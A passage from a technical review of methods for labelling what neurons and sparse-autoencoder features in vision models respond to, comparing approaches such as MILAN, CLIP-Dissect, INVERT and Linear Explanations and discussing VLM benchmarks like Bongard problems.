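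ImageSet2Text isn't reliable either, since the judge rejected about two thirds of its answers on the web images and three quarters on the paintings. Riccio and colleagues also tested whether its descriptions contain enough detail to tell two similar sets apart. They gave the descriptions to VisDiff, which looks for differences between two sets of images and normally starts from BLIP-2 captions. On the hardest pairs, VisDiff's first answer was right 66% of the time with the descriptions and 61% with the captions. The gain was only two points on easy and medium pairs.

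In one study, 198 participants rated the descriptions 4.29 out of 5 for clarity but only 3.76 for accuracy. The comparison descriptions were deliberately bad (one type described completely different things from those in the images), so scoring higher than them is weak evidence that the descriptions are good.

A system like this would describe a unit's top images more thoroughly than a caption summary. But its description still wouldn't show whether the unit responds to the dog or the snow, since both would pass the 80% check.

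### Describing masked regions first

More recent vision-language models (VLMs) accept many images at once, so they can be asked for the shared concept without captioning each image first. Liao, Yang and Wei (2026), in *When Structured Sparse Autoencoders Learn Consistent Concepts Across Modalities*, found that this often failed for SAE features. They wanted to label both the image regions and the words that activate each feature in a VLM called Qwen2.5-VL-7B.

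Their direct method gave the masked top images to a VLM with 30 billion parameters and asked it for the common concept. Their two-stage method had a smaller VLM, with 8 billion parameters, describe each masked region separately, and then had a language model with 30 billion parameters summarise the descriptions. For the two-stage method, they also widened each mask by one patch on every side to give the VLM a little context.

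The direct method produced a summary for 66.4% of layer 5 features, and the two-stage method for 98.8%. The two-stage method was also well ahead in the three deeper layers tested. Liao and colleagues attribute the gap to how much the direct method has to do in one step. Masked regions may be small, broken into pieces or mixed with background, and the VLM must recognise what each one shows, ignore the noise, compare the regions and find a concept that covers them. The two-stage method describes one region at a time, which separates recognition from comparison.

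One feature responds to Big Ben. The direct method answered "no common characteristic" for the feature's images, while the two-stage method gave "tall ornate clock tower with pointed spire". Both methods found "Big Ben" in the text that activated the feature, where the words repeat, so the direct method could compare examples well enough when they were already in words. The two-stage method's visual label is imprecise, since it fits many other clock towers.

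The 98.8% figure is the share of features for which the method produced some summary, of the images or of the text, whether or not the summary was correct. A language model given ten short descriptions can nearly always find something they share, even when the feature is incoherent and "no common characteristic" would be the better answer. Among the layer-5 features that had both a visual and a textual summary, the two agreed for only 29.4%, which gives some reason to doubt the summaries. Some of these features may really respond to different things in images and in text, but wrong summaries would produce the same disagreement.

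The result may also depend on the masks and on the model. Bai and colleagues tried replacing both BLIP and GPT-3.5 Turbo with GPT-4o, and in many of their examples the labels were about equally good. They used whole images and crops, which are easier to recognise than masked fragments. The original pair of models seemed better for units where BLIP captioned the images better than GPT-4o did, but Bai and colleagues judged this from examples and reported no scores.

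## Showing all the images to one model

Most recent labelling studies skip the captions and prompt a VLM with the whole exemplar set to name what the images have in common. The VLM could in principle identify a visual property that captions leave out, such as the dark shape against a pale background in the ten photographs of dogs on snow. *LLM-assisted Concept Discovery* (Hoang, Vu and Thai, 2024) was an early study that used a multimodal language model to name what neurons respond to without a fixed list of concepts.

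### Three set-ups

In *Large Multi-modal Models Can Interpret Features in Large Multi-modal Models*, Zhang, Shen and colleagues (2024) used a large VLM to explain the features of a smaller one. They trained an SAE with 131,072 features on LLaVA-NeXT-8B, an open VLM with 8 billion parameters, and labelled 5,000 of the features with LLaVA-OneVision 72B. For each feature, they took the five images out of 46,684 with the highest mean activation and blacked out everything except the most active patches.

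Their prompt tells the VLM that it is a "meticulous AI researcher" investigating a neuron. The VLM must describe only the visible regions, briefly and without interpretation, as in one of the sample answers, "mesh-like structures". If it finds no meaningful pattern, or sees only a few scattered spots, it must answer "Unable to produce descriptions".

This last instruction lets the VLM flag an incoherent feature. But a VLM may decline too often, as happened with the Big Ben feature when Liao and colleagues used the direct method.

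The prompt in *Sparse Autoencoders for Interpretable Out-of-Distribution Detection* has no such option. It tells GPT-5.5, an OpenAI model from 2026, that each feature "looks for some particular thing in an image". It then gives three solved examples, with the answers "white and brown dogs", "vibrant yellow and orange colors" and "spiders on a spider web". The second example is useful because it shows that a colour is an acceptable answer. But the third combines an animal with its surroundings, which could encourage the model to answer "dogs on snow" for a feature that responds only to snow.

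De Santis, Tong and colleagues (2026), in *Learning Concept Bottleneck Models from Mechanistic Explanations*, needed labels to build concept bottleneck models, classifiers that first detect named concepts in an image and then choose a class using only those concepts. They took the concepts from an existing classifier's SAE features and had GPT-4.1 name them. For each feature, they gave GPT-4.1 ten images that activate the feature, with the most important regions highlighted, and ten that don't.

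They also told GPT-4.1 not to use class names, and asked again if it used one. This suits their purpose, because a bird classifier that recognises a cardinal by the concept "cardinal" explains nothing. The rule is riskier for describing features, because a feature that responds only to cardinals would have to be called something like "red crest", which also fits other birds.

Naming a feature took 10 to 20 seconds and cost about two cents, so labeling the 2,648 concepts in the ImageNet model cost roughly $53.

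### How the three studies checked their labels

Zhang and colleagues had two people judge each of 60 labels against the highlighted regions, and the labels passed 75% of the time. GPT-4o judged 600 labels and accepted 89%. The samples differ, but the gap suggests that GPT-4o was more lenient.

They also had a segmentation model mark whatever each label named in the feature's top five images. The marked regions overlapped the active regions with an IoU of 0.20, compared with 0.005 for random images. The 0.20 is informative, but the comparison isn't, because a feature is inactive in most random images and the overlap would be close to zero for almost any label. All of these checks also concern only what the top images share.

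The out-of-distribution study applied its labels to images that nobody had chosen for a particular feature. For each image, GPT-5.5 judged whether the labels of the most active features fitted. The labels fitted ordinary ImageNet images more often than images unlike the training data, so they carry some information beyond the exemplar set. But GPT-5.5 was told to reject a label only if it clearly didn't describe the image, so a vague label would usually be accepted.

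De Santis and colleagues call a label "only a hypothesis" about the feature and didn't use the feature as the concept detector. Instead, they had GPT-4.1 mark whether each named concept was present in up to 1,000 images, and trained a new detector on the answers. Marking the images cost about seven times as much as naming the concept. The new detector is more likely to match its name, but its success is weak evidence that the name described the original feature.

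They also found that some concepts for moles referred to skin tone, probably because the highlighting changed how the skin around the mole looked and GPT-4.1 read too much into it. Highlighting is meant to show where a feature is active, but the VLM can end up describing its effects as well.

None of these studies could compare a label with a correct answer, because nobody knows exactly what an SAE feature responds to. But researchers can build sets of images that share a known concept and test whether VLMs find it.

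### Objects shared by two photographs

Ross, Bordes and colleagues (2025), in *What's in Common?*, made 10,586 pairs of images, each image showing three to seven everyday objects such as a mug, a pen or a candle. They photographed some of the scenes themselves and rendered the rest with a game engine, so that no model could have been trained on them. The model gets both images and a list of options, including "No objects are in common", and must pick exactly the objects that appear in both. For comparison, they also asked the model whether one object was present in one image.

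They tested 13 models and published the results in November 2025. These are five of them:

| Model | One object in one image | All shared objects in two images |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 77.3% | 35.1% |
| Llama 4 Scout | 80.3% | 35.1% |
| Qwen2.5-VL 32B | 70.3% | 24.2% |
| LLaVA-OneVision 72B | 77.7% | 14.8% |
| PerceptionLM 8B | 84.6% | 1.9% |

Ross and colleagues conclude that models can see the objects but struggle to reason across scenes. However, much of the drop in accuracy could come from the scoring. The lists they print contain seven objects, and an answer counts only if the model is right about all of them. If a model judged each object separately and was right 86% of the time, it would get all seven right about 35% of the time (0.86⁷ ≈ 0.35). So GPT-4o may have been no worse at each object than it was with single images. That can't be true of PerceptionLM, whose 1.9% corresponds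 to about 57% per object, not far above guessing. PerceptionLM wasn't trained on multiple images, and Ross and colleagues had to join each pair into one picture for it.

The kinds of error are more useful for judging labels. In 53% of answers, the model listed at least one object that the images did not share, and in 23% it listed two or more. Ross and colleagues call these hallucinations, although the count includes objects that are present in one image and missing from the other. The model also often left out shared objects. In 11 of the 20 randomly chosen mistakes that Ross and colleagues print, it only omitted shared objects or said that there were none.

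On a harder set of 12,600 rendered pairs, with 8 to 16 objects per scene, no model got more than about 1% of the lists right. On average, 76% of answers named at least one object that wasn't shared.

Accuracy also tended to be lower when the shared objects resembled one another, with correlations between −0.3 and −0.4 for most models. Ross and colleagues suggest that models may rely on which objects appeared together in their training images. If so, that would be a serious problem for labelling, since a VLM might report a cat that isn't there because the image shows a carton. But the correlation is weak evidence for this, because Ross and colleagues measured similarity by the two most alike objects in the shared set. A larger set is more likely to contain two similar objects and is probably also harder to get completely right.

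### A concept shown by four images

The images in an exemplar set often share a concept broader than one object, such as "animals" or "vehicles". *Show Me Examples* (Stracke, Bauer et al., 2026) tests whether models can infer such a concept from four images. The model also gets a fifth image that shows two things, such as a dog and a car, and must generate a new picture of the one that fits the concept. If the four images show animals, it should draw a dog, but it doesn't have to name the concept.

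People sorted 100 outputs from each model. The right concept appeared in 46% of outputs from Nano Banana, 40% from Gemini 2.5 Flash Image, 27% from BAGEL and 25% from ILLUME+, all 2025 models. Nano Banana is a nickname for Gemini 2.5 Flash Image, so the first two scores probably come from the same model and differ by chance. A model that Stracke and colleagues trained for the task scored 93%.

A model that ignored the four images and drew either the dog or the car would be right about half the time, so even the best score from a general-purpose model isn't evidence that it used the examples. That score also doesn't show that the model couldn't have named the concept. Of BAGEL's 73 failures, 33 were copies of the fifth image, 30 were unrelated pictures, and only 10 showed the wrong concept. ILLUME+ failed similarly. Many of these could be failures to follow the instructions or to generate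 a suitable picture, which wouldn't matter for a model that only has to write a label.

A second result is more relevant to exemplar sets, which often include an image that doesn't fit. In a larger test of their own model with five example images, Stracke and colleagues found that accuracy fell from 60% to 52% when they replaced one image with a random one, and to 40% when they replaced two. A VLM given five top images might be more or less robust than this, but one stray image in five is a large share of the evidence for any method.

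### Bongard problems

The 100 visual puzzles that Mikhail Bongard published in 1970 are closer to the labelling task, because the answer is a description in words. Each puzzle has twelve simple black-and-white drawings, six on the left and six on the right. The solver has to state a rule that all the drawings on the left obey and none on the right obey. The rule may be as simple as "triangles", with quadrilaterals on the right, or it may concern symmetry or which side of a curve a shape is on.

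Wüst, Woydt and colleagues (2025), in *Bongard in Wonderland*, gave all 100 puzzles to eight VLMs, three times each, and had GPT-4o mark the answers. They also ran easier versions in which the model chose from a list of rules. The table gives the average number of puzzles solved by five of the models, which date from 2024 and early 2025:

| Model | No list | List of 100 rules | List of 10 rules |
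|---|---|---|---|
| o1 | 43 | 57 | 91 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 31 | 37 | 80 |
| GPT-4o | 25 | 23 | 68 |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 25 | 27 | 67 |
| LLaVA-OneVision 72B | 7 | 6 | 37 |

The best of 20 human participants solved 68 of the 99 puzzles they tried. People were particularly far ahead on puzzles with spatial rules, where the best participants solved more than 60% and no model solved even a quarter. Every model failed every attempt at a puzzle whose drawings have shapes on the right side in one group and on the left in the other. When Wüst and colleagues asked which way individual spirals turn, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and GPT-4o nearly always answered "clockwise".

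A model may fail a puzzle because it never generated the right rule, or because it generated the rule but failed to select it. Wüst and colleagues tried to separate these cases by asking the models to list possible rules. o1's suggestions included the right rule for 72 puzzles, but it had solved only 44 in at least two of three attempts. LLaVA-OneVision 72B's suggestions included the right rule for 32 puzzles, and it had solved 5. This is a good reason to ask a VLM for several candidate labels and choose between them in a separate step.

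They also gave the models the correct rule and asked which side each drawing belonged to. Gemini 2.0 Flash did best, but it classified all twelve drawings correctly in only 30 puzzles. As with the lists of shared objects, this standard is strict, because a model that classified 90% of individual drawings correctly would get all twelve right only 28% of the time.

Models often stated the right rule for a puzzle and then misapplied it to that puzzle's drawings. o1 solved 44 puzzles but succeeded at both brainstorming and classifying on only 14 of them. Wüst and colleagues suggest that the models may guess a likely rule from the overall look of the set without checking it against each drawing. A VLM could write a label in the same way, so its label may not fit every exemplar even if it saw them all.

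Langenfeld, Beger and colleagues (2026), in *Bongards at the Boundary of Perception and Reasoning*, measured the application of rules drawing by drawing. They gave a model the correct rule and five examples from each side, and asked it to classify the remaining pair. In February 2026 they reported these results, along with the number of puzzles each model solved when it had to find the rule itself:

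| Model | Drawings classified correctly, given the rule | Puzzles solved out of 99 |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 77.5% | 24 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 83.5% | 44 |
| Human average, from Wüst and colleagues | not measured | 47 |

So these models could apply most rules reasonably well but often failed to find them. Langenfeld and colleagues improved the second result by separating finding a rule from applying it. The model first proposes a dozen rules. It then writes short programs for each rule that measure the drawings, and an optimiser tunes any numerical thresholds, such as how elongated a shape must be to count as "elongated". If no program classifies at least 90% of the examples correctly, the model applies the rule by reasoning in words. Claude 3.7 Sonnet solved 51 puzzles this way, and GPT-4o solved 31.

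The remaining failures occurred partly because Claude didn't think of the right rule. It could recognise triangles and concave curves in earlier puzzles, but it never proposed "triangle on the concave side of the arc", so checking the rules it did propose could not have found the answer.

Since the puzzles are more than 50 years old and their solutions are online, models may have memorized some of the answers. Langenfeld and colleagues tested this by swapping the two sides, which hardly changed how well the models classified drawings. But their test gave the models the correct rule, so it can't show whether models use memorized answers when they have to find the rule themselves.

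### Would the same errors affect labels?

Three of the errors in these tests have clear counterparts in labelling. A VLM may name something that appears in only some of the exemplars. It may leave out part of the shared concept, so that "dog on snow" becomes "dog". It may also miss a simple geometric property, such as a line that curves to the left.

Real labels show some evidence of the last problem. In Zhang and colleagues' results, labels that name a colour had an IoU of only 0.10 with the active regions, half the overall average. Scores from a CLIP-type model were also hardly higher when these labels were paired with the features' top images than with random ones (20.3 compared with 19.6), while the overall scores were 23.6 and 18.2. The scoring may explain part of this, because a segmentation model that is good at finding dogs may be poor at finding "red".

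The tests are a weaker guide for features that respond to objects. Exemplar sets consist mostly of natural photographs, which resemble VLMs' training images much more than Bongard's drawings do. Ross and colleagues found that models generally did better on their real photographs than on their rendered scenes. The objects in their images also take up between 2% and 22% of the image and appear together for no particular reason, whereas the thing that activates a unit is often large, and a mask can show where it is. Five or ten exemplars also give a VLM more chances than a single pair does to notice that an object is missing from some of the images.

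The tested models are also mostly older than the ones that now write labels. None of the four studies tested GPT-4.1 or GPT-5.5, so their scores don't show how often those two make these errors. The studies did include LLaVA-OneVision 72B, which wrote Zhang and colleagues' labels. It got 14.8% of the shared-object lists right and solved 7 of Bongard's 100 puzzles, yet people accepted three quarters of its labels. Describing what natural photographs share is probably much easier than either test, but people may also have accepted labels that were only roughly right.

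## Scoring candidate descriptions against the images

Captioners and VLMs can propose many descriptions of an exemplar set, and a labelling method then has to choose one. Choosing the description a person would most probably give on seeing the images favours generic phrases. "Animal" reasonably describes the ten photographs of dogs on snow, but it also describes many other sets of images. A specific description also shares its probability with its paraphrases, such as "dogs in winter" and "snowy dogs", so each of them may end up less likely than "animal".

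### Pointwise mutual information

MILAN, the method in *Natural Language Descriptions of Deep Visual Features*, compares how likely a description is for this exemplar set with how likely it is for any set. Let E be the exemplar set and d a description. Then p(d|E) is the probability that a person who sees E would write d, and p(d) is the probability that a person would write d about any unit at all. The *pointwise mutual information* (PMI) of d and E compares their joint probability with what it would be if they were unrelated:

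pmi(d; E) = log [p(d, E) / (p(d) p(E))]

Since p(d, E) = p(d|E) p(E), the p(E) cancels, which leaves

pmi(d; E) = log p(d|E) − log p(d)

A score of zero means that the images make the description no more likely than it was without them. By Bayes' rule, PMI also equals log p(E|d) − log p(E), and p(E) is the same for every candidate. The description with the highest PMI is therefore the one that makes this exemplar set most probable. "Animal" scores poorly because most sets that people would call "animal" don't show dogs on snow.

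PMI has the opposite fault, though, because it rewards rare phrases even if they hardly fit. It also counts common words such as "the" against a description, so searching directly for the highest PMI tends to produce ungrammatical text. MILAN therefore uses a weighted form:

wpmi(d) = log p(d|E) − λ log p(d)

With λ = 0, this picks the likeliest description, and with λ = 1 it is ordinary PMI. MILAN uses λ = 0.2. The table shows the scores for three descriptions of the dog photographs, with invented probabilities and natural logarithms:

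| Description | Probability for these images | Probability for any unit | Score at λ = 0 | Score at λ = 0.2 | Score at λ = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| animal | 0.2 | 0.1 | −1.61 | −1.15 | 0.69 |
| dog on snow | 0.05 | 0.001 | −3.00 | −1.61 | 3.91 |
| huskies at dusk | 0.0002 | 0.000001 | −8.52 | −5.75 | 5.30 |

At λ = 1, "dog on snow" scores well above "animal", but "huskies at dusk" scores higher than both. At MILAN's λ of 0.2, "animal" scores highest. "Dog on snow" is 4 times less likely than "animal" for these images and 100 times less likely in general, so the two tie at λ = log 4 / log 100 ≈ 0.30. MILAN's correction is therefore mild, since a phrase 100 times less likely than "animal" in general outscores it only if "animal" is less than about 2.5 times as likely as that phrase for these images.

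### How MILAN estimates the probabilities

Both probabilities come from models that the MILAN team trained on MILANNOTATIONS, their dataset of human descriptions. It covers about 20,000 units from seven models. Six of the models are versions of AlexNet, ResNet-152 (a much deeper classifier) and BigGAN (an image generator), with one version of each trained on ImageNet and another on Places365, a dataset of scene photographs. The seventh is DINO, trained on ImageNet images without their labels. For each unit, three workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk saw the top 15 images with the active regions highlighted, and each worker summarised what those regions contained in one sentence.

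MILAN estimates p(d|E) with a captioner that takes all 15 images together. An image classifier first turns each image into features from five of its layers, so that they cover colours and edges as well as objects. The activation mask weights these features towards the active region. MILAN estimates p(d) with a small language model trained only on the text of the descriptions. To find a label, MILAN builds descriptions word by word and keeps the 50 that the captioner scores as most likely, which would probably not include a phrase like "huskies at dusk". It then reranks those 50 by the weighted score.

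To test the method on a network it had not learned from, the team trained it on the descriptions for the other six. They then used BERTScore, which compares texts with a language model, to measure how closely its labels agreed with the human descriptions. (The scale seems to differ from that of the BERTScores in Bai and colleagues' comparison, which were all above 0.8.)

| Network | Network Dissection | MILAN, likeliest description | MILAN, reranked |
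|---|---|---|---|
| AlexNet, ImageNet | 0.24 | 0.34 | 0.38 |
| AlexNet, Places365 | 0.21 | 0.31 | 0.37 |
| ResNet-152, ImageNet | 0.25 | 0.27 | 0.35 |
| ResNet-152, Places365 | 0.22 | 0.30 | 0.31 |

Reranking helped on all four networks, but the gain varied a lot. On the ImageNet ResNet, the most likely description was barely better than Network Dissection's single concepts, so most of MILAN's advantage there comes from reranking. On the Places365 ResNet, reranking made almost no difference.

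MILAN's score of 0.35 is higher than the 0.21 agreement among the people who described the same units in the ImageNet ResNet. This may be partly because MILAN uses short, common phrases. Its descriptions average 2.7 words, compared with 4.5 for the human ones, and it used only about 1,000 different words in more than 51,000 descriptions, while people used 4,600 in 60,000.

The failures fall into three kinds. Some labels are vague, such as "similar color patterns" for a unit that a person described as "sea life". Some name the wrong thing, such as "noodle dishes" for a unit whose top images include brass instruments. Others describe the context instead of the marked region, as when MILAN labeled a unit "athletes" though its active regions showed the crowd. This last kind probably occurs because features from a classifier's later layers also reflect what surrounds each position, so the mask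 can't completely exclude the context.

Oikarinen and Weng also found that MILAN's labels were often too generic. For example, a version trained only on ImageNet networks labelled a bus unit "vehicles". They judged the labels themselves while comparing MILAN with their own method, CLIP-Dissect, but a low λ and a small vocabulary would be expected to make labels more generic.

### Matching a unit to a word list

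CLIP-Dissect chooses a label from a list of words instead of generating text, so it can score every candidate. It picks the word whose CLIP similarities to the images in the probing dataset best match the unit's mean activations on those images.

The matching rule greatly affects how often the chosen description is correct. Oikarinen and Weng tested several rules on the 1,000 output units of ResNet-50, using the ImageNet class names as candidates. Cosine similarity between a word's similarity scores with the images and the unit's activations on them gave the right name for 15.9% of the units, probably because it puts too much weight on images that barely activate the unit. Their best rule, softWPMI, was right for 95%. Output units are an easy case, though, because the right name is always among the candidates.

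SoftWPMI adapts the weighted PMI to a word list. The simpler version first converts each image's similarities into probabilities over the list, so that p(t|x) is the probability of word t for image x. It then multiplies these probabilities across the top images. If the word fits one of those images very badly, the whole product is close to zero. SoftWPMI avoids this by giving each image a probability m(x) of belonging to the exemplar set:

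softWPMI(t) = Σ log [1 + m(x)(p(t|x) − 1)] − λ log p(t)

The sum runs over the probing dataset. The value of m(x) falls steadily from 0.998 for the top image to 0.97 for the 100th, and is zero for all the others, so their terms are log 1 = 0 and have no effect. When m(x) is 0.97, the term can't go below log 0.03, or about −3.5, however badly the word fits, so a few stray images can't rule out an otherwise good label.

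Here λ is 1, and p(t) measures how well the word fits the exemplar sets of all the units in the same layer. Words for themes common in the layer therefore score lower. Dreyer and colleagues labeled 146 of the 2,048 units in the last layer of a ResNet-50 "dog". In a layer like that, the penalty for "dog" would be large, and a breed name would be more likely to be chosen.

SoftWPMI uses only the 100 images that activate the unit most, and their order. A photograph of a ski slope that leaves the unit inactive has no effect on the score for "snow", so the label describes what the top images share. Oikarinen and Weng found that labels tended to fit the top 0.1% of images quite well, but that images from the top 1% and 5% often showed something only slightly related.

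CLIP-Dissect also ignores where in the image the unit is active, which causes mistakes in early layers. It chose "zebra" for a unit that probably detects stripes and "underwater" for one that probably detects blue. The human annotators made the second mistake too. CLIP-Dissect completely missed a unit that responds to white backgrounds, and it would probably miss the background if the dog photographs came from a unit like that.

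The length of the list matters as well. The table shows how similar the labels for the same output units were to the class names, according to the sentence encoder mpnet:

| Word list | Similarity to the class names |
|---|---|
| 3,000 common words | 0.42 |
| 10,000 common words | 0.47 |
| 20,000 common words | 0.53 |
| The class names themselves | 0.97 |

The large last step shows that even a vocabulary of 20,000 common words leaves out a lot. This is a serious problem for hidden units, because nobody knows in advance which words would describe them.

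CLIP-Dissect can sometimes find a concept that is missing from the images. Oikarinen and Weng ran it with CIFAR-100, a collection of small photographs that includes no dogs or birds. It still gave the right breed for 46 of 118 dog output units and the right species for 22 of 59 bird output units. In two of these cases, it identified herons from pictures of dolphins and dinosaurs. A label from CLIP-Dissect may therefore name something that no image in the exemplar set shows, and some of these labels will be wrong.

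### The nearest text to an average image

SemanticLens, from Dreyer and colleagues, crops about 30 top images to the parts that matter most to the unit and uses a CLIP-type model to turn each crop into a vector. It then averages the vectors and picks the closest text on its list. Averaging reduces the influence of anything that varies between images, such as the dogs' collars or a fence in the background. It can't remove what all the images share, so the average for the ten photographs would still reflect both the dog and the snow.

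SemanticLens also subtracts a baseline, which is the average vector's similarity to an empty text. In Dreyer and colleagues' formula, this baseline is the same for every candidate label of a given unit, so unlike the p(d) term in PMI, it can't change which label comes first or penalise a generic one. Instead, it sets a zero point for the scores. A unit gets a label only if its best candidate is closer to the images than the empty text is, by a large enough margin.

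That option proved useful when Dreyer and colleagues examined a ResNet-50's units for the class "ox". For three units, no label on the list matched better than the empty text. Dreyer and colleagues looked at the images and found that these units responded to Indian people, palm trees and watermarks, all of which often appear in ImageNet's photographs of oxen. Forcing SemanticLens to choose the nearest label could have hidden that the classifier was using things other than the ox.

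### Ranking concepts by AUC

INVERT, the method of Bykov, Kopf and colleagues, in *Labeling Neural Representations with Inverse Recognition*, asks how well a unit's activation separates images that contain a concept from images that don't. It needs a dataset in which people have already labelled the images, but not the pixels. Its score is the *area under the curve* (AUC):

AUC = share of pairs in which the image with the concept activates the unit more than the image without it

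The score compares every image that has the concept with every image that lacks it. A score of 0.5 is chance, and 1 means every image with the concept activates the unit more than every image without it. Unlike in CLIP-Dissect, images of empty ski slopes that don't activate the unit lower the score for "snow".

INVERT can also join concepts with AND, OR and NOT. It builds these formulas step by step, because trying all of them would take too long. If the dataset had labels for dogs and snow, INVERT could distinguish "dog AND snow" from "dog OR snow", a difference that a single word can't express.

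A high AUC can be misleading for a rare concept. Bykov and colleagues used 50,000 ImageNet images, 50 for each of 1,000 classes. Suppose all 50 images of one class activate a unit more strongly than 99% of the images from other classes do. The AUC is then about 0.99, but about 500 images from other classes activate the unit even more strongly. AlexNet's Monarch unit has a similar problem.

AUC also tends to favour labels that are too specific, whereas choosing the most likely description tends to favour ones that are too general. In four ImageNet classifiers, Bykov and colleagues found that single classes generally had the highest AUC. Their method can require a label to cover a minimum share of the dataset, which gives broader labels but lowers the AUC. Longer formulas recover some of the lost AUC.

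INVERT also includes a useful test of whether an AUC differs from 0.5 by more than chance would explain. But passing it is weak evidence for a label chosen by searching through many candidates. Bykov and colleagues' list had 1,473 concepts, including 473 broader categories, and if none of them were related to the unit, about seven would still pass at p < 0.005.

The test also can't detect when a better concept is missing from the list. INVERT gave one unit the statistically significant label "African chameleon". Bykov and colleagues then added 50 images with Chinese watermarks, 50 with Latin ones, and the two matching concepts. The label changed to "Chinese text", with an AUC of 0.99. Presumably many of the chameleon photographs had Chinese watermarks, so the first label reflected a real correlation but was wrong.

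### Describing a unit as a weighted sum

AUC depends only on the order of a unit's activations, not their size. Oikarinen and Weng (2024), in *Linear Explanations for Individual Neurons*, try to predict the activations themselves. They argue that a label has to cover more than the top images, because those account for very little of what a unit does. They set each unit in ResNet-50 to zero in turn and measured how much this changed the network's accuracy and loss on each of 50,000 images. The 15 images that activated a unit most, which MILAN would use, accounted for 0.26% of its total effect on average, even though each had almost nine times the effect of an average image. The top 100 accounted for 1.5%, and the top 10% for 31%.

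A Linear Explanation is a weighted sum of concepts, such as 3 × snow + 2 × dog. The method has three steps.

1. **Estimate which concepts are present.** SigLIP, a CLIP-type model, gives each concept a probability of being in each image. SigLIP judges each concept separately, so a photograph can score highly for both "dog" and "snow". In CLIP-Dissect, the words on the list compete for a total probability of 1.
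2. **Narrow down the list.** A regression predicts the unit's activation from all the concepts at once, with a penalty that pushes most of the weights towards zero.
3. **Build the sum.** Starting from the concepts with the largest weights, the method adds one at a time. It stops at ten, or earlier if another concept would hardly improve the prediction.

One unit they examined, neuron 136 in ResNet-50, closely resembles the dogs-on-snow example. It activates most strongly on images related to snow and skiing, and less strongly on dogs and similar animals. The other methods they compared described only the snow.

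A weighted sum also shows how the ten photographs could lead to a wrong description if a method uses only top images. If a unit's activation were 3 × snow + 2 × dog, a dog on snow would give 5, an empty ski slope 3 and a dog on a sofa 2. With enough photographs of dogs on snow, the top images would all show that scene, and "dog on snow" would describe them perfectly. But the description would wrongly imply that the unit is inactive for the empty ski slope and the dog on the sofa.

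A Linear Explanation is harder to use for the reverse case, a unit that is active only when a dog and snow appear together. No sum of "dog" and "snow" can describe this unit exactly, because each concept adds the same amount whether or not the other is present. The list would need to include the phrase "dog on snow". INVERT can describe the unit as "dog AND snow", but its formulas can't express that snow activates a unit more than dogs do.

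Weighted sums can partly make up for a missing word, although the result may need interpretation. In a version of the method that uses only ImageNet's labels, the sum for neuron 136 begins 2.78 × snowmobile + 2.60 × ski + 1.97 × sled. ImageNet has no "snow" class, so the sum combines objects usually found on snow. A reader can guess the common factor here, but this would be difficult with less familiar objects. Someone who took the sum literally would also expect the neuron to respond to a snowmobile in a garage.

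On new images, Linear Explanations had an average correlation of 0.38 with the activations of ResNet-50 units, about twice that of CLIP-Dissect's single words. A correlation of 0.38 still accounts for only about 14% of the variation in activation. In *Rethinking Crowd-Sourced Evaluation of Neuron Explanations*, Oikarinen, Yan and colleagues (2025) also found Linear Explanations the best overall in a study with human raters.

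### Fixed lists and generated phrases

The five methods differ in which images affect the score, what kind of label they can produce, and what stops a generic label from winning:

| Method | Images that affect the score | Form of the label | What counts against a generic label |
|---|---|---|---|
| MILAN | Top 15 | Free text | People use it for many other units |
| CLIP-Dissect | Top 100 | One entry from a list | It fits many other units in the layer |
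| SemanticLens | About the top 30 | One entry from a list, or none | Nothing explicit |
| INVERT | All | Concepts joined by AND, OR and NOT | It fits images that leave the unit inactive |
| Linear Explanations | All | Weighted sum of up to ten concepts | It fits images that leave the unit inactive |

Only INVERT and Linear Explanations directly test a label against images outside the exemplar set, which makes them better suited to finding out what the unit responds to. But both need data on which concepts each image contains, so INVERT is limited to concepts that someone has labelled, and Linear Explanations to concepts that SigLIP can recognise.

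A generated phrase isn't limited to a fixed list, but it can name something that isn't in the images. Scoring doesn't necessarily catch this error. In MILAN, the captioner that proposes a phrase also supplies p(d|E), so if it mistakes brass instruments for noodles, it will probably also rate "noodle dishes" highly. It seems safer to have one model write the candidates and another score them.

Bouanani and colleagues tested this combination with a list made up of the roughly 21,000 class names in ImageNet-21k and phrases that a VLM had written from the units' top images. They used four methods to choose labels from the list: CLIP-Dissect, SemanticLens, Linear Explanations and their own extension of SemanticLens, which uses contrasting images. They scored each chosen label by generating images from it and measuring how strongly those images activated the unit, as a share of the unit's highest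 activation on real images.

The added phrases raised the average score for every method in all four models, by about 8% in relative terms. For CLIP-Dissect on ResNet-50, for example, the score rose from 31% to 36%. The methods chose an added phrase for only 34 to 83 of the 200 units in each model, but the gains show that even a list of this size is missing some useful labels.

A longer list of candidates doesn't help if the method selects a poor description from it. One unit in ResNet-101 seems to respond to green sports courts and similar places. From the enlarged list, CLIP-Dissect selected "miniature schnauzer", SemanticLens selected "distinct tail" and Linear Explanations selected "jade green". Images generated from these labels activated the unit at no more than 4% of its maximum. The list also contained "miniature golf", whose images reached 21%, but only the method that uses contrasting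 images selected it.

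## Comparing with similar images that do not activate the unit

Bouanani and colleagues examined an SAE feature that responds to spider webs. Nearly all of its top images also show a spider, and the existing labelling methods they tried produced the label "spider" or "garden spider". Pictures they generated from these labels activated the feature only weakly, while pictures of a "spider web" activated it strongly.

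This is the same kind of spurious label as "cat" for the unit that responds to cartons. A better captioner or VLM wouldn't help, because nearly all the images do contain a spider.

An image with both a spider and a web fits either label, "spider" or "web". An image of an empty web is more informative because it activates the feature without a spider. The feature's fifth-ranked image shows an empty web, but a summary of what most of the images share will leave it out. An empty web also can't rule out that the feature responds to spiders as well as webs. To show that a spider alone isn't enough, researchers need an image of a spider without a web. Such an image doesn't activate the feature, so it won't be among the top images and they have to look for it elsewhere.

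Contrasting images have to resemble the exemplars. A photograph of a city street leaves the web feature inactive, but it contains neither a spider nor a web, so it can't help decide whether the feature responds to spiders or to webs.

### Describing the difference between two sets

With two sets of images, the task becomes finding a description that is true more often of set A than of set B. Dunlap, Zhang and colleagues (2023), in *Describing Differences in Image Sets with Natural Language*, call this set difference captioning. They built VisDiff to compare datasets and models, and Riccio and colleagues later used it to test their own descriptions. VisDiff doesn't label units, but it shows how well the comparison works when someone supplies both sets.

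VisDiff has two stages.

1. **Propose.** BLIP-2 captions 20 random images from each set. GPT-4 reads both groups of captions and writes ten descriptions that are more likely to be true of A. VisDiff does this three times with different samples and pools the results.
2. **Rank.** A CLIP-type model measures how well each description matches every image in both sets. The score is the AUC (the measure INVERT uses) for telling A from B by these matches. VisDiff drops any description whose matches don't differ significantly between the sets.

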